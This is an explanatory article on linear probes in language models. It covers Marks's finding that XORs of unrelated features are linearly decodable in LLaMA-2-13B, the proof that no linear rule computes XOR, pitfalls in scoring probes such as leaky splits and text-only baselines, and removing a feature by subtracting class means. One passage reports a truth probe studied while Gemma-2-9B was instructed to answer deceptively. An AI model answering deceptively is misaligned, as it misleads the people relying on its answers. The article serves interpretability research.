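# Linear probes for negation and XOR in language model activations, and what removing a feature's mean does and does not erase

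## What a linear probe reads, and why XOR is a special case

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they carry some fact about the input. For a language model, the fact might be that a sentence contains the word "not", or that the sentence is true. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers use such a simple classifier because a large network trained on the same activations could work out a complicated fact for itself, while a weighted sum picks up only what the language model already represents in a simple form. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the method to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio in 2016.

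The exclusive or (XOR) of two yes-or-no facts is true when exactly one of them is true. No weighted sum of the two facts can compute it, so representing both facts in a model does not by itself make their XOR readable by a linear probe. But in January 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks found that linear probes could read XORs of unrelated facts from a language model, even after he had subtracted class means so that no linear probe could read one of the two facts on its own.

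### Activations and the residual stream

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model looks up a vector of numbers for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

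Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update, leaving out normalization steps, as

x_mid = x + attention(x)
x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Both blocks add to the vector rather than replacing it, so at any depth the vector at a token position is the original token vector plus everything the earlier blocks have added there. This running sum is the residual stream, and *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on running probes inside live systems, describes it as the standard place to probe. Here, "activation" means the residual stream vector at one layer and one token position. In LLaMA-2-13B, the Meta model that Marks used, it has 5,120 coordinates.

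A probe's results depend on which token's activations it reads. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran a model on a prompt that ended with the true claim that Toronto is in Canada and stored its activations. They then ran the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", swapped in the stored activations one at a time, and measured how far each swap pushed the model toward answering TRUE. The swaps that mattered were at the city name, the statement's last word and closing punctuation, and the very end of the prompt. The model seems to gather information about the whole statement over its last word and punctuation, which is why experiments of this kind usually read the full stop. Activations over the last word sometimes vary mostly with the word itself, so statements ending in "China" cluster together whether or not they are true.

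### Fitting and scoring a probe

A binary feature is a yes-or-no property of a text, such as whether it contains "not", and doesn't depend on any model. A linear probe for the feature computes the score w·x + b, where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant that sets the threshold. A positive score means "yes". Changes to the activation at right angles to w don't affect the score, so the probe reads only one direction in activation space.

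Researchers usually find w in one of two ways. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts the weights until the correct labels are as probable as possible on the training examples. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives a typical recipe: take the activation at the final token, subtract the overall mean of the dataset, fit a probe without a constant for 1,000 steps with a penalty on large weights, and hold back 30% of the data for testing. (Subtracting one overall mean shifts every activation by the same amount and cannot hide a feature. Subtracting a separate mean for each class can.)

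The other method needs no optimization. It sets w to the mean activation of the "yes" examples minus the mean activation of the "no" examples. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe.

The two methods can give different directions from the same data. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish a feature's representation vector, which the feature adds to the activation, from its probe vector, whose dot product with the activation recovers the feature. Suppose "mentions a cat" adds (1, 0) to a two-number activation and "is happy" adds (1, 1). If the two features are independent, the difference in class means for "cat" is (1, 0), which is its representation vector. This is a poor probe because it gives a happy text without a cat the same score as an unhappy text with one. The vector (1, −1) recovers "cat" perfectly because it is at right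 angles to what "happy" adds, but it is not the direction in which "cat" moves the activation.

Logistic regression tends toward vectors like (1, −1). Marks and Tegmark consider this a weakness when the aim is to find the feature's own direction. For classification, they correct the difference in means by multiplying it by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. In the cat example, with a little random noise added to the activations, this turns (1, 0) into a vector that points in nearly the same direction as (1, −1).

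The methods often have similar accuracy. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe on true and false statements and got the best results from logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which also fits a weighted sum. Mass-mean probes did reasonably well. A small neural network did worse, so a more flexible probe doesn't always score better.

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly. It should be measured on examples outside the training set, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit even random labels on a few thousand examples. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the probe's decision threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" example scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" example, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, and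 0.5 is chance level. If every activation in a new dataset shifts by the same amount along w, accuracy may fall to 50% while AUROC stays at 1.

### What "the model represents f" can mean

A successful probe invites the statement that the model represents the feature f. That statement covers at least three claims of different strength.

The weakest claim about a feature f is that it is linearly decodable, meaning that some linear probe predicts it on held-out data better than the relevant baseline. This can be true even if the model does not represent f itself. If every negated sentence in a dataset is longer than ten words and every other sentence is shorter, a probe that detects length can score perfectly on negation.

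A stronger claim is that f has its own direction, so that changing f while holding other features fixed moves the activation along a vector that those features don't already account for. The strongest claim is that the model uses f, so that altering the information about f at that place changes the model's output. Marks's write-up of the XOR experiment uses "linearly represents" to mean that a linear probe can decode the feature, though he notes that he would normally reserve the term for something stronger, which requires at least that the model use the direction.

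A linear probe can decode a quantity from a token's activations even when later positions don't use that quantity from there. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to report one digit of a number N written in base B, where D gives the position of the digit. The answer is N/B^D, rounded down, modulo B. At the token for D, linear probes recovered the rounded quotient almost perfectly (R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect prediction). The researchers then replaced what the answer positions read from that token with what they would have read in a different problem. The answer never changed when the other problem differed only in N or only in B, but 99.84% of answers switched to those of the other problem when it differed only in D. Since the quotient depends on all three numbers, this shows that the answer positions were getting only D from that token,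 not the quotient. Even before training, probes did well on such intermediate quantities, in some cases nearly as well as afterwards. The network could still use the quotient by some other route, although a wider search found little sign of one.

Two probes with similar accuracy can also differ in how much their directions affect the model's output, so accuracy is not enough to infer how much the model uses a direction. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model moved toward calling them true, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is the model's confidence in true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on statements about cities, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference in means scored 0.77. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were nearly equal (0.55 and 0.58), so the result does not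 establish a general ranking of the methods.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a single truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was instructed to answer deceptively. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of many simpler components. Of the 100 components most aligned with the probe, 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing shared components flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing an equal number of components that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The overlap is far above chance, so the probe was not reading noise, but most of the components it weighted heavily made little difference to the answer.

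Other models show the same separation between what can be decoded and what controls predictions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between a concept and its parent category were decodable in all four models it tested, but in Qwen3 14B the corresponding directions often only weakly controlled the model's word predictions. An older test removes the direction a probe has found and checks whether the model's performance drops. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits this test to Elazar and colleagues.

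### Why no linear rule computes XOR

Two binary features, a and b, with 1 for true and 0 for false, give the four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). A linear rule assigns each point the score w₁a + w₂b + c, where c is a constant.

A linear probe can compute AND with the rule a + b > 1.5, which holds only for (1,1). Lowering the threshold to 0.5 gives OR. A probe can therefore decode both from any activation in which a and b have their own directions, even if the model doesn't compute AND or OR or give either a separate direction.

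For XOR the rule would have to meet four conditions:

- (0,1) is true, so w₂ + c > 0
- (1,0) is true, so w₁ + c > 0
- (0,0) is false, so c ≤ 0
- (1,1) is false, so w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0

Adding the two conditions for the true points gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. Adding the two for the false points gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no such rule exists. *Chapter 8*, a university lecture text on neural networks, also gives a geometric version. The segment joining the two true points crosses the segment joining the two false points at (0.5, 0.5), so no straight line can separate the two segments. Of the 16 possible true-or-false functions of two binary features, all except XOR and its negation are linearly separable.

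Adding dimensions does not by itself let a linear probe read XOR. Suppose a and b each shift the activation by their own fixed vector, whatever the value of the other. The four activations are then the corners of a parallelogram, even in 5,120 dimensions, with the XOR-true pair on one diagonal and the XOR-false pair on the other. Because the diagonals share a midpoint, any linear score has the same average over both pairs, so no threshold on that score can separate them.

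A linear rule can still get three of the four points right. OR, for example, errs only on (1,1). If the four combinations are equally common, a probe that has found only a and b can therefore reach 75% accuracy on XOR, so the baseline is 75% rather than the 50% for a single balanced feature. With unequal groups the baseline is higher, because a linear rule can get every combination right except the rarest. If that combination makes up 10% of the data, the baseline is 90%. A probe with 75% accuracy can still have an AUROC at chance. When the four combinations are equally common and lie at the corners of a parallelogram, every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for XOR, because the scores of the true pair and the false pair are symmetric about the same midpoint.

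The easy case of AND depends on a and b each taking only two values in the activation. In the comments under Marks's write-up, a reader proposed two coordinates spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a true when the first exceeds 0.5 and b true when the second does. AND is then the upper right quarter of a square, and no line separates it exactly from the rest. The points (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) both lie outside the quarter, but their midpoint, (0.7, 0.7), lies inside, and any linear rule that accepts the midpoint must also accept at least one of the two points. A linear rule can still come close, since accepting points whose coordinates sum to more than 4/3 is right 11 times in 12. Marks agreed and suggested that his claim holds when each of the four combinations of a and b forms a cluster around its own mean, with a spread that is small compared with the distances between clusters.

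### A third direction

A linear probe can read XOR once the activation contains a component that depends on a and b jointly. The algebra is simplest with +1 for true and −1 for false, because the product ab is then −1 when a XOR b is true and +1 when it is false.

| a | b | ab | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | false |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | true |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | true |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | false |

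A simple model of the activation, apart from a constant and random noise, is

x = s_a·a·u_a + s_b·b·u_b + s_ab·(ab)·u_ab

Here u_a, u_b and u_ab are orthogonal unit vectors. The saliences s_a, s_b and s_ab measure how strongly the activation varies along each direction. Marks and Tegmark describe salience in terms of variance, but here s_a is the standard deviation along u_a when the four combinations are equally common.

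If s_ab is zero, the four points form a flat rectangle and the impossibility proof applies. If s_ab is greater than zero, two opposite corners move above the plane and the other two move below it. A probe with weights −u_ab and no constant then gives the score −s_ab·(ab), which is positive exactly when the XOR is true. Because the four points now form a tetrahedron, a flat boundary can separate them in any grouping, so all 16 functions of a and b are decodable.

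Without noise, any positive s_ab is enough to decode the XOR, however small. With noise, accuracy depends on the size of s_ab relative to the noise along u_ab. If that noise is Gaussian, a probe that reads only u_ab is right 84% of the time when s_ab equals the noise's standard deviation, 97.7% when it is twice as large and 99.9% when it is three times as large. These figures don't depend on s_a or s_b, so an XOR can be almost perfectly decodable even if it accounts for a tiny share of the variation in the activations.

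A probe needs larger weights to read a feature with lower salience. To produce scores of +1 and −1 along a direction with salience s, it needs a weight of 1/s. *Compressed Computation* (2025) shows this effect in a toy network trained on a problem about AND, where both a plain input feature and its XOR with another input are decodable. The readout weight vector for the XOR is about 2.4 times as long as the one for the plain feature. Common fitting methods penalize large weights, so when either direction would fit the training data, the probe will rely more on the plain feature.

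The model assumes perpendicular feature directions for convenience. Garg and colleagues prove that a network can hold many more linearly readable features than it has coordinates, provided that only a few are active at a time. With more features than coordinates, the directions cannot all be perpendicular. A linear probe can still read XOR if u_ab has a component perpendicular to the plane of u_a and u_b. A probe along that component responds only to the product of a and b, not to either one separately.

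## Fitting probes for negation and XOR, and checking the score

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had suggested that a language model that linearly represents two features may also represent their XOR, even if it has no obvious use for it. Shah made the claim only about the prompts he and his colleagues were studying, though he guessed that XORs are common in neural networks. Marks thought the claim was wrong even for those prompts and ran his experiment to refute it.

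### The cities experiment

Marks started from two datasets he built with Tegmark. One holds about 1,500 statements of the form "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and the other holds their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each text has three yes-or-no features: has_alice (it starts with "Alice:"), has_not (it contains "not") and label (the statement as a whole is true). The three features give eight combinations, or cells, with about 375 texts in each.

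| Text | has_alice | has_not | label | has_alice XOR has_not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand. | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Alice: The city of Tijuana is in the United Arab Emirates. | yes | no | no | yes |
| Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela. | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy. | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bob: The city of Calgary is in Canada. | no | no | yes | no |
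| Bob: The city of Kaifeng is in Mexico. | no | no | no | no |
| Bob: The city of Shanghai is not in Mexico. | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Bob: The city of Chicago is not in the United States. | no | yes | no | yes |

He ran every text through LLaMA-2-13B and kept the residual stream vector at layer 14 for the final token, which is always the full stop. He then fitted logistic regression probes on 80% of each dataset, about 2,400 texts in all, and scored them on the remaining 600.

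Probes for the XORs had "perfect or very-near-perfect" accuracy. The probes for has_alice XOR has_not and has_not XOR label still worked after separate means were subtracted from the affirmative and negated statements.

Of these two XORs, has_alice XOR has_not is more surprising. The feature has_not XOR label is "yes" exactly when the city really is in the named country, whether or not the statement contains "not". There is good reason for a model with some geographic knowledge to represent that. But has_alice XOR has_not groups affirmative statements from Alice with negated statements from Bob. Marks cared most about this case because he could think of no reason for a model to represent that group.

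Marks also tried two variants. In one, he moved the name to the end of the text and read the activation at the name instead of the full stop. In the other, he dropped the cities and used passages of random text generated by LLaMA-13B, each followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", with has_true XOR has_banana as the target. Probes again decoded the XORs almost perfectly. He fitted new probes for each variant, so the results show that XORs are decodable in several kinds of text, but not that they lie along the same direction in all of them.

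### Weaker replications and the 75% baseline

Two attempts by readers of Marks's write-up gave weaker results. One reader put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of 100,000 Amazon reviews and probed a private model for whether the name was Alice, whether the review was positive, and the XOR of the two. The probes scored above 90% on each feature alone but at most 75% on the XOR, depending on the layer. The reader called the result preliminary and had low confidence in it.

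A score of 75% is no better than the baseline for a probe that reads both features perfectly and computes their OR. The baseline is lower when the probe reads the features imperfectly. Suppose it reads the two features correctly with probabilities p and q, and its errors are independent. The XOR of its two readings is then correct with probability r = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and the OR of the readings matches the true XOR with probability 1/4 + r/2. For p = q = 0.9 that is 66%. So if the reader's two features were near 90%, a score of 75% might contain a weak XOR signal, while if they were near 100% it contains none. (A linear probe adds up graded scores instead of combining finished yes-or-no readings, so these figures are only a guide.)

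In the other attempt, readers tested Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model from a family whose developers released copies saved throughout training. The readers found XOR accuracy above 75% only at the last layer and at training step 16,000. A public fork of Marks and Tegmark's code, *geometry of truth*, adds support for running the XOR test on Pythia models at different stages of training.

Neither result contradicts what Marks saw in LLaMA-2-13B, since the models and, in the Amazon case, the texts were different. But both are evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis, that any language model represents the XOR of any two features it represents. A replication can also fail because of a bug in the code. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct was at chance, with an AUROC of 0.534, while the code was inserting the start-of-text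 token twice. Fixing the duplication changed both the score and the choice of layer, although the paper lacked the controls needed to interpret the new score.

### Why only held-out scores count

Marks had 2,400 training texts and 5,120 numbers per activation. With more numbers per activation than texts, a linear probe can fit any labels, so its accuracy on the training texts is uninformative.

A probe with weights w fits the training labels perfectly if w·xᵢ = yᵢ for every training activation xᵢ, where yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1. This gives 2,400 equations in 5,120 unknowns. If no training activation is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have a solution for any labels, even wrong or meaningless ones. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (2026) proves a result of this kind by building the solution. For each training activation xᵢ, there is a vector vᵢ whose dot product is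 1 with xᵢ and 0 with every other training activation. The weights w = y₁v₁ + y₂v₂ + … then give each example a score equal to its label.

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how far this goes. For N points in d dimensions, the number of labelings that a linear rule with a constant can reproduce is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The formula assumes general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points in a plane falling on one line. It gives all 2^N labelings when N is at most d + 1 and exactly half of them when N is 2(d + 1). For d = 5,120, a probe can therefore fit every labeling of up to 5,121 texts and half of the labelings of 10,242 texts. In so many dimensions the change around that point is abrupt, so it can still fit almost every labeling of 8,000 texts and almost none of 100,000.

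XOR is the standard illustration of Cover's result. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) uses it as an example of a problem that a linear rule can't solve in two dimensions but can solve in many. This might seem to explain Marks's finding that a probe can separate the XOR in 5,120 dimensions.

The theorem doesn't explain the finding, because it is about a fixed set of points. Suppose that has_alice and has_not each shift the activation by their own fixed vector, with no joint component, and that everything else about the text adds random noise in the remaining dimensions. A probe can then reach 100% on the training texts by fitting their noise, but the fitted weights don't help on new texts, which have different noise. On held-out texts this probe would score no better than 75%, apart from chance variation. With 600 independent test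 texts, the standard error around 75% is about 1.8 percentage points, which is far too small to account for a near-perfect score.

### Keeping related statements together

A held-out score is meaningful only if the test texts aren't related to the training texts in a way that reveals their labels or pushes the probe toward the wrong ones. For example, some of Marks's probes scored well below 50% on held-out statements in a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights. In the comments under his write-up, a reader asked how this was possible, since a probe that finds nothing should do no worse than chance.

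The commenters traced it to the random split. Suppose that ten statements mention India, five true and five false, and that eight go into training and two into the test set. If the training set happens to get five true ones and three false ones, a probe with nothing better to go on may learn that "India" means "true". But both remaining statements are then false, so it gets both wrong. Whenever the training set leans one way, the test set has to lean the other way. For a probe that follows the training majority and guesses when there is a tie, the expected accuracy on the two India statements is 28%. (The split is even with probability 5/9, which gives 50%, and otherwise the probe scores zero.)

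Marks agreed that his training and test sets were not independent, but said people split small datasets this way all the time. One reader suggested drawing both sets at random with replacement, which removes the forced imbalance but lets the same statement appear in both. Marks instead reran the test on 10,000 inputs of the "true"/"false" and "banana"/"shed" type, mainly to check that a larger dataset doesn't give accuracies far below 50%.

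Each city statement is more closely related to its own negation, which has the same name, city and country and differs in one word. If the samples from the two datasets are drawn independently, 80% of test statements have their negation in the training set. A probe that has memorized something about "Oslo" and "Venezuela" will tend to give a test statement the same label as its negation. Whether this raises or lowers the probe's test score depends on the target.

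| Probe target | Labels of a statement and its negation | Effect of separating the pair |
|---|---|---|
| has_alice | same | raises the score |
| has_not | opposite | lowers it |
| label | opposite | lowers it |
| has_alice XOR has_not | opposite | lowers it |
| has_alice XOR label | opposite | lowers it |
| has_not XOR label | same | raises the score |

Memorizing pairs would have lowered the score on has_alice XOR has_not, so it cannot explain why that score is near-perfect. Memorization could have raised the score on has_not XOR label, because a probe that memorizes a city and country gets both members of the pair right.

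Several papers from 2026 measure the size of such effects. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* uses a dataset with two versions of every question, one with a passage that conflicts with what the model has memorized and one with a passage that doesn't, so the two versions have opposite labels. When the rows were split at random, a probe at layer 8 had a held-out accuracy of 24.4%. Keeping both versions of each question on the same side of the split raised this to 56%, and the best layer reached about 88%. The scores from the random split bear so little relation to those from the grouped split that they are also useless for choosing which layer to probe.

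The same error can lower one score and raise another within one project. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes two probes for which of two replies people preferred. The first read single replies and scored 21.75%. Of its test replies, 74% had their partner in the training set, with the opposite label. The second read the difference between the two replies' activations and scored 84.5%. Its dataset contained each difference twice, once with the sign reversed. For a probe without a constant, reversing the sign of the input also reverses the score, so anything the probe had memorized about a training pair was also right for the reversed copy.

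Exact duplicates shared between the training and test sets can also inflate a probe's score. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), researchers trained a probe to distinguish two models fine-tuned on random halves of unrelated data. They expected it to find no difference, but its AUROC was close to 1. They then compared the activation vectors bit by bit and found that some appeared in both the training and test sets.

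The usual remedy is to put each group of related examples entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. For the city statements, a group should contain at least a statement and its negation. Grouping by country is stricter and also deals with the India problem, since no test country then appears in the training set. Sometimes grouping makes little difference, but confirming that requires running the experiment with and without it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected corrupted reasoning in five models, and keeping all variants of a base problem together changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003.

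### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Refitting the probe on randomly reassigned labels tests the whole procedure. Random labels have no pattern that carries over to new examples, so the held-out score should be near 50% even if the probe fits the training set perfectly. *To See or To Please* (2026) applies this check to models that process both images and text, where probes detected with at least 99% accuracy whether the model had received the real image. The researchers took 1,000 activations from the real-image condition, randomly assigned half of them to each class and fitted the same kind of probe. Mean accuracy across layers was between 47.8% and 48.6% in three models, and no layer exceeded 53%. So the high scores did not come from a probe that can separate any two sets of activations.

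John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a different check in 2019, the control task, which measures how well a probe can memorize. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "cat" might always be "yes" and "dog" always "no". Because the same words appear in the test set, a probe that has memorized their labels can score well on held-out sentences. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97% on the real task and 95% on the control, its selectivity is 2 points, and most of the real-task score could come from memorized words.

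Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used control tasks on a problem where the answer is an XOR with negation. Each item has two sentences that differ in one word, and the model must decide whether the first entails the second. "Flowers" entails "plants", so "they are holding flowers" entails "they are holding plants". With "not" in both sentences, the relation reverses, so "they are not holding plants" entails "they are not holding flowers". Reversing the relation between the two words flips the correct answer, and so does adding "not" to both sentences or removing it from both.

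A version of the language model BERT trained on an ordinary entailment dataset was right on 94.4% of the items without "not" and 2.2% of the items with it, as expected of a model that reads the word relation well and ignores the negation. After further training on negated items, Geiger and colleagues probed the model for the word relation and for the final answer, and reported selectivity alongside accuracy. They noted that selectivity can't exceed about 50 points, because a control task with two labels gives at least chance accuracy. The probe results were consistent with a model that computes the relation and then reverses it, but the researchers did not regard probes as conclusive and then intervened on the activations.

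More recent work often combines the two ideas by computing selectivity against a probe trained on shuffled labels. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) probed models for the answers to cause-and-effect questions based on stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The probes recovered the answer that the story supports at least 96.9% of the time in all eight models, with a selectivity of 30 to 36 points.

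Control tasks need adapting for the city statements. Giving each country a random label is easy and would show how much a probe can memorize about place names. But has_alice and has_not each depend on a choice between two wordings, and randomly labeling two options only reproduces the feature, its opposite or a constant. For the XOR, the natural control is a random grouping of the four combinations of has_alice and has_not. Once the XOR has its own direction, a linear probe can separate the four combinations in any grouping, so the XOR should do no better than the controls, and low selectivity would not be a sign of memorization.

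### What a classifier can do with the text alone

A probe's score may also reflect only the wording of the input. Training a classifier on the text of the same examples instead of the activations, with the same split, can test this. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this for probes that detect unsafe prompts. Each prompt becomes a list of word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily than common ones (TF-IDF), and logistic regression learns one weight per word. The researchers tried four inputs: single words, single words with adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and the length of the prompt. They used the best, the character sequences, as the baseline.

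Text-only classifiers often do far better than chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) used a probe to sort questions into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies tasks by how demanding they are. Chance was 16.7%, but word counts alone gave 73%, so a probe that scored 75% would have barely improved on them. The baseline can also differ between classes in one dataset. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) compared probes with text-only classifiers at recognizing the steps of a model's written reasoning. The probes did better overall in all three models, but the text-only classifier did slightly better at recognizing the step of breaking a problem into parts, which models introduce with stock phrases.

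Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, scored every probe by its margin over the strongest of four text-based baselines. The probes read the activation just before a model began to answer a factual question. For predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, they beat the best baseline by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B the margin was 2.2 points, within the variation between folds. For predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, the margin was about 3 points or less, and negative on obscure questions. Kazei cautions that the probe should come out slightly ahead even if the activations add nothing, because its score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of only four classifiers.

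A harder version of the comparison uses texts whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026), a study of whether Llama 3.1 8B's activations can be used to predict which capabilities a query calls for, includes 220 such queries. Probes were right on 79% of them and three text-based classifiers on about 62%. The gap was wider when a prediction had to be right on all three of the study's dimensions, with probes at 60% and the text-based classifiers at 36–39%.

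A text-only classifier can predict has_not perfectly with a single weight on the word "not". A perfect probe for has_not therefore shows only that the activation at the full stop contains information about whether that word appeared. A probe for label could rely on words that partly predict truth. For example, China has many large cities, so a carelessly built list of true statements would mention it often, and a probe could use "China" as a sign of truth. Marks says he took care to prevent this when he prepared the datasets.

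A classifier that gives one weight to "Alice" and another to "not" cannot beat 75% on the XOR, because it is a linear rule on two features and the impossibility proof applies. Adding adjacent word pairs as features doesn't help, since "Alice" and "not" are never next to each other. If a linear probe on the activations gets close to 100%, the model itself must have combined the two words nonlinearly.

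Marks noticed that this causes a problem for text-only baselines in general. If activations contain XORs of word features, a linear probe can use combinations of words that a word-count classifier cannot. The probe can then beat the classifier without detecting anything deeper than words, although people usually take such a result as evidence that it does. Suppose each film review in a dataset comes with a proposed verdict, "positive" or "negative", and the probe must tell whether the verdict is correct. "Positive" is probably correct if the review contains "great", and "negative" is probably correct if it doesn't. The XOR of those two word features therefore helps predict the answer without any understanding of the review. A fairer baseline would give the text-only classifier combinations of words from anywhere in the text, or let it be nonlinear.

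### Holding out words and constructions

Another way to check whether a probe detects negation or only a particular word is to test it on wording that was not in its training data. In Marks's data, "not" is the only sign of negation, so a probe for negation can't be distinguished from a probe for that word. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) introduces a corpus that could help separate the two, with more than 200 expressions of negation, including single words such as "never", multi-word expressions, and affixes such as the "un" in "unhappy". If a probe trained on "not" also picked out sentences with "never" and "unhappy", that would be strong evidence that it detects more than one word. The results may be uneven, because when the researchers gave models extra training on the corpus, affixes improved their handling of negation much more than single words did. This suggests that models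 do not treat all forms of negation alike.

Geiger and colleagues held out vocabulary in their entailment task. If "plants" and "flowers" appeared under "not" during the extra training, neither word appeared in the negated test items. BERT still got 90% of those items right, so it must have learned to reverse the relation between words in general.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) has the clearest numbers for probes. Its test sentences come in pairs that describe the same action but differ in moral character, such as lying to one's parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a younger brother. The pairs use four constructions, which vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles. The words that differ are mild in isolation, but a word-count classifier still reached 63% accuracy when both sentences in each pair were kept on the same side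 of the train-test split. Reblitz-Richardson then trained on three constructions and tested on the fourth, which shares almost none of the distinguishing words. The word-count classifier's accuracy fell to 59.8%. Probes on the language model OLMo-2 1B reached 84.8%, almost the same as their 85.8% when no construction was held out.

This design also addresses much of the concern about XORs of words. A combination such as "lied" with "humiliate" doesn't help in a construction where neither word occurs, so if a probe had relied on such combinations, its score would have dropped as the score from word counts did.

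Other probes have done less well under the same kind of test. Ding and Zhang used five templates for their causal questions. Probes scored at least 95% within each template but averaged 67.2% when trained on one and tested on another. In a separate experiment, they held out two families of questions. On one of them, the probe's accuracy dropped to 8.3% while the model's own answers stayed 100% correct. Accuracy that far below chance means the probe's direction still separated the examples, but with the sign reversed. Transfer to a different benchmark depended on the layer. Accuracy was 84–91% at layer 24 but 51–61% at layer 16, so testing only layer 16 would have suggested that the probe had learned nothing general.

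How much to hold out depends on the claim. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* trained probes on four of five types of reasoning error and tested them on the fifth, holding out each type in turn. The probes could still flag errors of the held-out type. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed for properties such as whether someone had acted intentionally. They held out one of eight types of scenario at a time, and fitted separate probes for Chinese and English so that the test set could not contain a translation of a training story. A comparable test of the XOR on the city statements would hold out countries, sentence patterns or both. Marks tested how probes for label transferred between subsets of his data. They transferred well from "Alice:" to "Bob:" but worse from affirmative to negated statements.

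### Scores at the ceiling

When several probes all score close to 100%, you can't usefully compare them by accuracy. In Marks's data, the probes for the plain features and their XOR all scored that high, but the features were not equally prominent in the activations. Marks looked at the principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary, ordered from most variation to least. The feature has_not showed up along the first component and has_alice along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onward.

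Adding noise is one way to reveal such differences. Reblitz-Richardson fits a probe as usual, then adds increasing amounts of random noise to the test activations until accuracy falls below 60%, at a level called the critical noise. If a probe reads a single direction with salience s and there is no other noise, accuracy falls to 60% when the added noise has a standard deviation of about 4s. If the XOR had a fifth of the salience of has_not, its critical noise would also be a fifth as large, even if both probes scored 100% on clean activations.

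In Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, probe accuracy stayed at 74–75% whether the model was fine-tuned on stories, repeated moral slogans or general text. But the probe for the slogan-trained model failed at lower noise than the other two. Correcting for the slogan-trained model's smaller activations removed about two-thirds of that gap. The correction matters even more when comparing layers. Activations in the late layers of OLMo-2 1B are roughly eight times as large as in the early ones, so a fixed amount of noise disturbs them much less. Late layers seemed to tolerate 7 to 15 times as much noise as early layers before rescaling, but only about twice as much after it.

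## Removing a feature by subtracting class means

Marks also ran a version of the cities experiment in which he removed has_not, the most prominent of the features, as follows:

1. Divide the activations into two classes, those of negated statements and those of affirmative ones.
2. Compute the mean activation of each class.
3. Subtract from every activation the mean of its own class.
4. Fit new probes for all the features.

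Both classes then have a mean of zero. With z = 1 for a negated statement, z = 0 for an affirmative one, and class means μ₁ and μ₀, the edit is

x′ = x − μ_z

After class-mean subtraction, or centering, linear probes could no longer detect has_not, but they could still detect two of its XORs. Contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a truth direction without labels, also prepares its data this way.

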